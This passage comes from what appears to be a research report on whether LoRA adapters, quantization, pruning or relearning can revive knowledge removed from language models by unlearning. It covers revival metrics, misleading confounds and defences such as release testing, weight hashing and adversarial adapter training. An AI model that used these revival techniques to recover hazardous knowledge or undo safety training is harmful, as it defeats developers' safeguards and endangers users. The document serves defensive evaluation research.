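Unlearning lowered the score by 0.81, so revival is (0.28 − 0.03)/0.81 ≈ 0.31. The invented scores for the original and the reference are close to the published scores for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 0.881 and 0.116. A public SimNPO version scores 0.075, so 0.07 for the unlearned model is also realistic. The two scores with an adapter are guesses.

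Relearning suggests how large the values can be in practice. Training a new LoRA adapter on two of the 20 authors raised the score on the other 18 from 0.206 to 0.458 after NPO, and from 0.001 to 0.260 after RMU. The same training lowered the reference model's score from 0.116 to 0.092. The formula gives about 0.41 for NPO and 0.32 for RMU. Old adapters with values anywhere near these would be a serious problem.

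Small revival values can be meaningless, because unlearning often pushes the score below that of a model never trained on the authors. The public RMU version, for example, scores 0.001. If an adapter raised that to the reference's 0.116 and did nothing to the reference, revival would be 0.115/0.880, or 0.13, although the model would have no more knowledge of the authors than the reference. A stricter measure subtracts the adapted reference's score from the adapted unlearned model's and divides by the gap between the original and the reference. In the invented example, this is (0.35 − 0.15)/(0.88 − 0.12) ≈ 0.26. Both measures are worth reporting.

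The formula can also understate revival. Suppose the adapter lowers the original model's score from 0.88 to 0.60 because it makes the model phrase answers differently. The unlearned model would then be unlikely to score above 0.60 with that adapter, so 0.35 would be a larger share of what was possible. Testing the adapter on the original is necessary to detect this drop.

The 400 questions cover only 20 authors, and answers about the same author probably tend to return together. Error bars should therefore come from resampling authors rather than questions, which will make them wider.

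### Results that mislead

A model can assign a higher probability to the right answer and still fail to write it. Rounding an NPO-unlearned TOFU model's weights to four bits raised its score from 0.209 to 0.353, and setting the smallest 20% of its weights to zero closed 42% of the gap to the original model. Yet on 20 of the forgotten questions, neither version wrote the correct names, book titles or awards. A direct test should therefore also check free-text answers, and it should exclude any model whose output has become incoherent.

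An adapter can also improve a damaged model across the board. The reference model doesn't control for this, because unlearning never damaged it. In Polowczyk and colleagues' image experiments, EraseDiff had removed nudity from Stable Diffusion but made its images much worse overall, raising the FID (a measure of image quality on which lower is better) from 17 to 233. A new adapter brought the FID down to 59, while nudity on ordinary prompts rose from 0% to 7%. Some of that rise may only show that the model could draw people again. On TOFU, a similar rise in performance on retained authors would be a warning sign that the adapter had improved the model generally.

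Fewer refusals could also look like revived knowledge, particularly with unlearning methods that train a model to say it doesn't know. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* measured refusals separately.

Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP also reward guessing. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) therefore reports the share of above-chance accuracy that unlearning removes. For Zephyr RMU's biology score, with chance at 25%, this is (63.7 − 31.2)/(63.7 − 25), or 84%. The revival formula doesn't need this correction because it uses only differences, so a constant 25% cancels out. But a model that has stopped producing valid answer letters can score below 25%, and an adapter that only restores the format will then appear to revive knowledge. Shuffling the answer options helps detect a preference for one letter.

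A revival of zero means little if the adapter does nothing on the new base. The experimenter should therefore test the adapter's own task on all three models, and a few short prompts are not enough. On Aharon and colleagues' ten prompts, the Llama 3 adapter looked no more unusual on Llama 3.1 than sound adapters did, yet adding it to a merge of four others lowered the GSM8K score by more than 20 further points. If the adapter fails only on the reference model, the gain there will probably be too small and the revival figure too high.

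### Which mechanism is at work?

Several mechanisms could raise the score, and the controls can separate most of them:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The old adapter raises the unlearned and reference scores equally | The adapter's own data supplied the answers |
| Old adapter and −D both revive knowledge, and so do random updates that disturb ordinary text equally | Almost any disturbance breaks the suppression |
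| Old adapter revives knowledge, −D lowers the score, random updates do little | D opposes the unlearning |
| Fresh adapter revives knowledge, old adapter doesn't | Training has to respond to the unlearning |
| Score stays flat as strength rises, then jumps | The suppression has a threshold |
| Scores on forgotten and retained authors rise together | The adapter repairs general damage |
| Revival disappears when the file's full-module copies are left out | The file restored original weights |

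Real results may well be mixtures. To test the third row further, the experimenter can replace D with the corrected adapter D + cU, where c is the cancelled share. If revival disappears, direct cancellation was probably the cause, but if it persists, the adapter is interfering in some other way. The correction should use the strength at which the adapter is tested.

Tests on TOFU cannot settle the question for Zephyr, because facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove permanently than facts learned in the original training. A second round of tests should use harmless facts from the original training, such as Deeb and Roger's historical dates. No model retrained without those facts would be available for comparison, so the adapter's training data must not contain or imply the test facts, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment.

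### What can a developer do?

A developer can test an unlearned model against existing adapters before releasing it. Popular models have many adapters. Liu and colleagues collected 958 for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and 1,956 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Their filter excluded adapters that train individual vocabulary entries, but a release test should include them because their files can contain weights from the original model.

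If none of 300 randomly chosen adapters revives the knowledge, the share that would is probably below 1%, by the usual rule of dividing 3 by the number of tests. In a pool of 958, up to about nine adapters could still revive it. Stacks of adapters are much harder to cover, because 958 adapters make 458,403 pairs, so the developer could start with the adapters that individually moved the forget score most. The test should also include compressed versions of the model, because people rarely run models at full precision, as *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* notes.

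Recording exact base versions would prevent accidental mismatches. Aharon and colleagues searched for adapters for two popular models and randomly sampled 80 of the public ones they found. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base from the one tested. Many would work well on their own base. The Llama 3 adapter was more misleading, because its web page listed it as suitable for Llama 3.1 while its configuration file listed Llama 3 as the base.

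A strict name check would flag every old adapter on an unlearned model if the developer renamed the model. A cryptographic hash of the weights works even if the name stays the same. Aharon and colleagues' signature covers the model's configuration and the first three weight files, but Llama 3.1 8B normally has four. Unlearning that changed only the fourth would leave the signature unchanged, so a developer should hash all four.

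Developers who publish their own adapters can retrain them for the unlearned model. Retraining is a form of relearning, so the new adapters need the same release test. If an official adapter contains forgotten material, *MAAT* (2026) offers a way to unlearn it within the adapter file. The method keeps the base model frozen and raises the adapter's error on the forget set while limiting the effect on other answers. It then removes some of the adapter's rank-one components and subtracts a task vector.

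Another option is to customise the model first and remove the knowledge last. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* does this with mixture-of-experts models, which contain subnetworks called experts. The method moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts, fine-tunes the complete model and removes those experts before delivery. The knowledge is still present during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning has nothing to restore. This protects the developer's own customisation, but users can still add adapters trained on the original model afterwards.

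### Training a model to withstand adapters

A developer can also train the model with hostile adapters attached. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) generates these adapters with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. The hypernetwork takes the language model's activations on a harmful request and produces LoRA matrices designed to make the model comply.

Training alternates between two phases. The hypernetwork first learns to produce adapters that make the harmful answer y_h more likely than the safe answer y_s. It is then frozen, and the language model learns to prefer the safe answer with the hostile adapter in place, using the loss

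L = −E[ log σ( log p(y_s|x) − log p(y_h|x) ) ]

where p is the probability given by the model *with* the adapter. A separate loss on the model without the adapter preserves ordinary abilities. This is much cheaper than running a full fine-tuning attack at every step. Wang and colleagues' ILU, by contrast, never adds an adapter during training.

Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote by fine-tuning models on four tasks, with harmful examples making up a fifth of the data. Afterwards, an average of 6.3% of the answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 15.2% for ordinary fine-tuning without a defence, 12.2% for RMU and 7.3% for Booster, the best rival. With 1,300 test requests, the one-point lead over Booster amounts to about 13 answers per task. Booster did better after fine-tuning on GSM8K, with 6.5% of its answers unsafe, compared with 8.8% for AntiDote. In a broader comparison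 of ten models, AntiDote beat Booster on nine. Its accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks was about the same as without a defence.

These results concern whether a model will give harmful answers, not whether unlearned knowledge returns. The attacks also used new fine-tuning runs, jailbreak prompts and similar methods rather than adapters trained on an earlier version of the model. Old adapters should be easier to resist in one respect, because nobody designed them to break the model. But the hypernetwork generates its adapters for particular harmful prompts, while a house-style adapter makes the same change for every input and may disturb the model in ways that the hypernetwork's adapters did not.

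Defences of this kind can also fail when the attack gets stronger. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested another one, PATCHER, against harmful LoRA training at rank 32. At a low learning rate, attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against PATCHER, but only 1.3% of the time against a model with no special defence. At five times that learning rate, they succeeded 61.0% and 67.5% of the time. A developer who tests old adapters only at normal strength could similarly overestimate how well the unlearning holds up.

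For unlearning, it would make sense to train against real adapters as well as generated ones. The developer would choose U to minimise

E_D[ L_forget(W₀ + U + D) ] + λ · L_retain(W₀ + U)

where E_D is an average over a pool of existing adapters, L_forget penalises forgotten answers and L_retain protects everything else. The pool should include the adapter at strength zero, so that the model also forgets when no adapter is loaded. A second retain loss, with the adapters attached, may be necessary to keep the adapters useful, since otherwise the easiest solution might be a model on which they stop working. The developer should keep some adapters out of the pool and use them for the release test.
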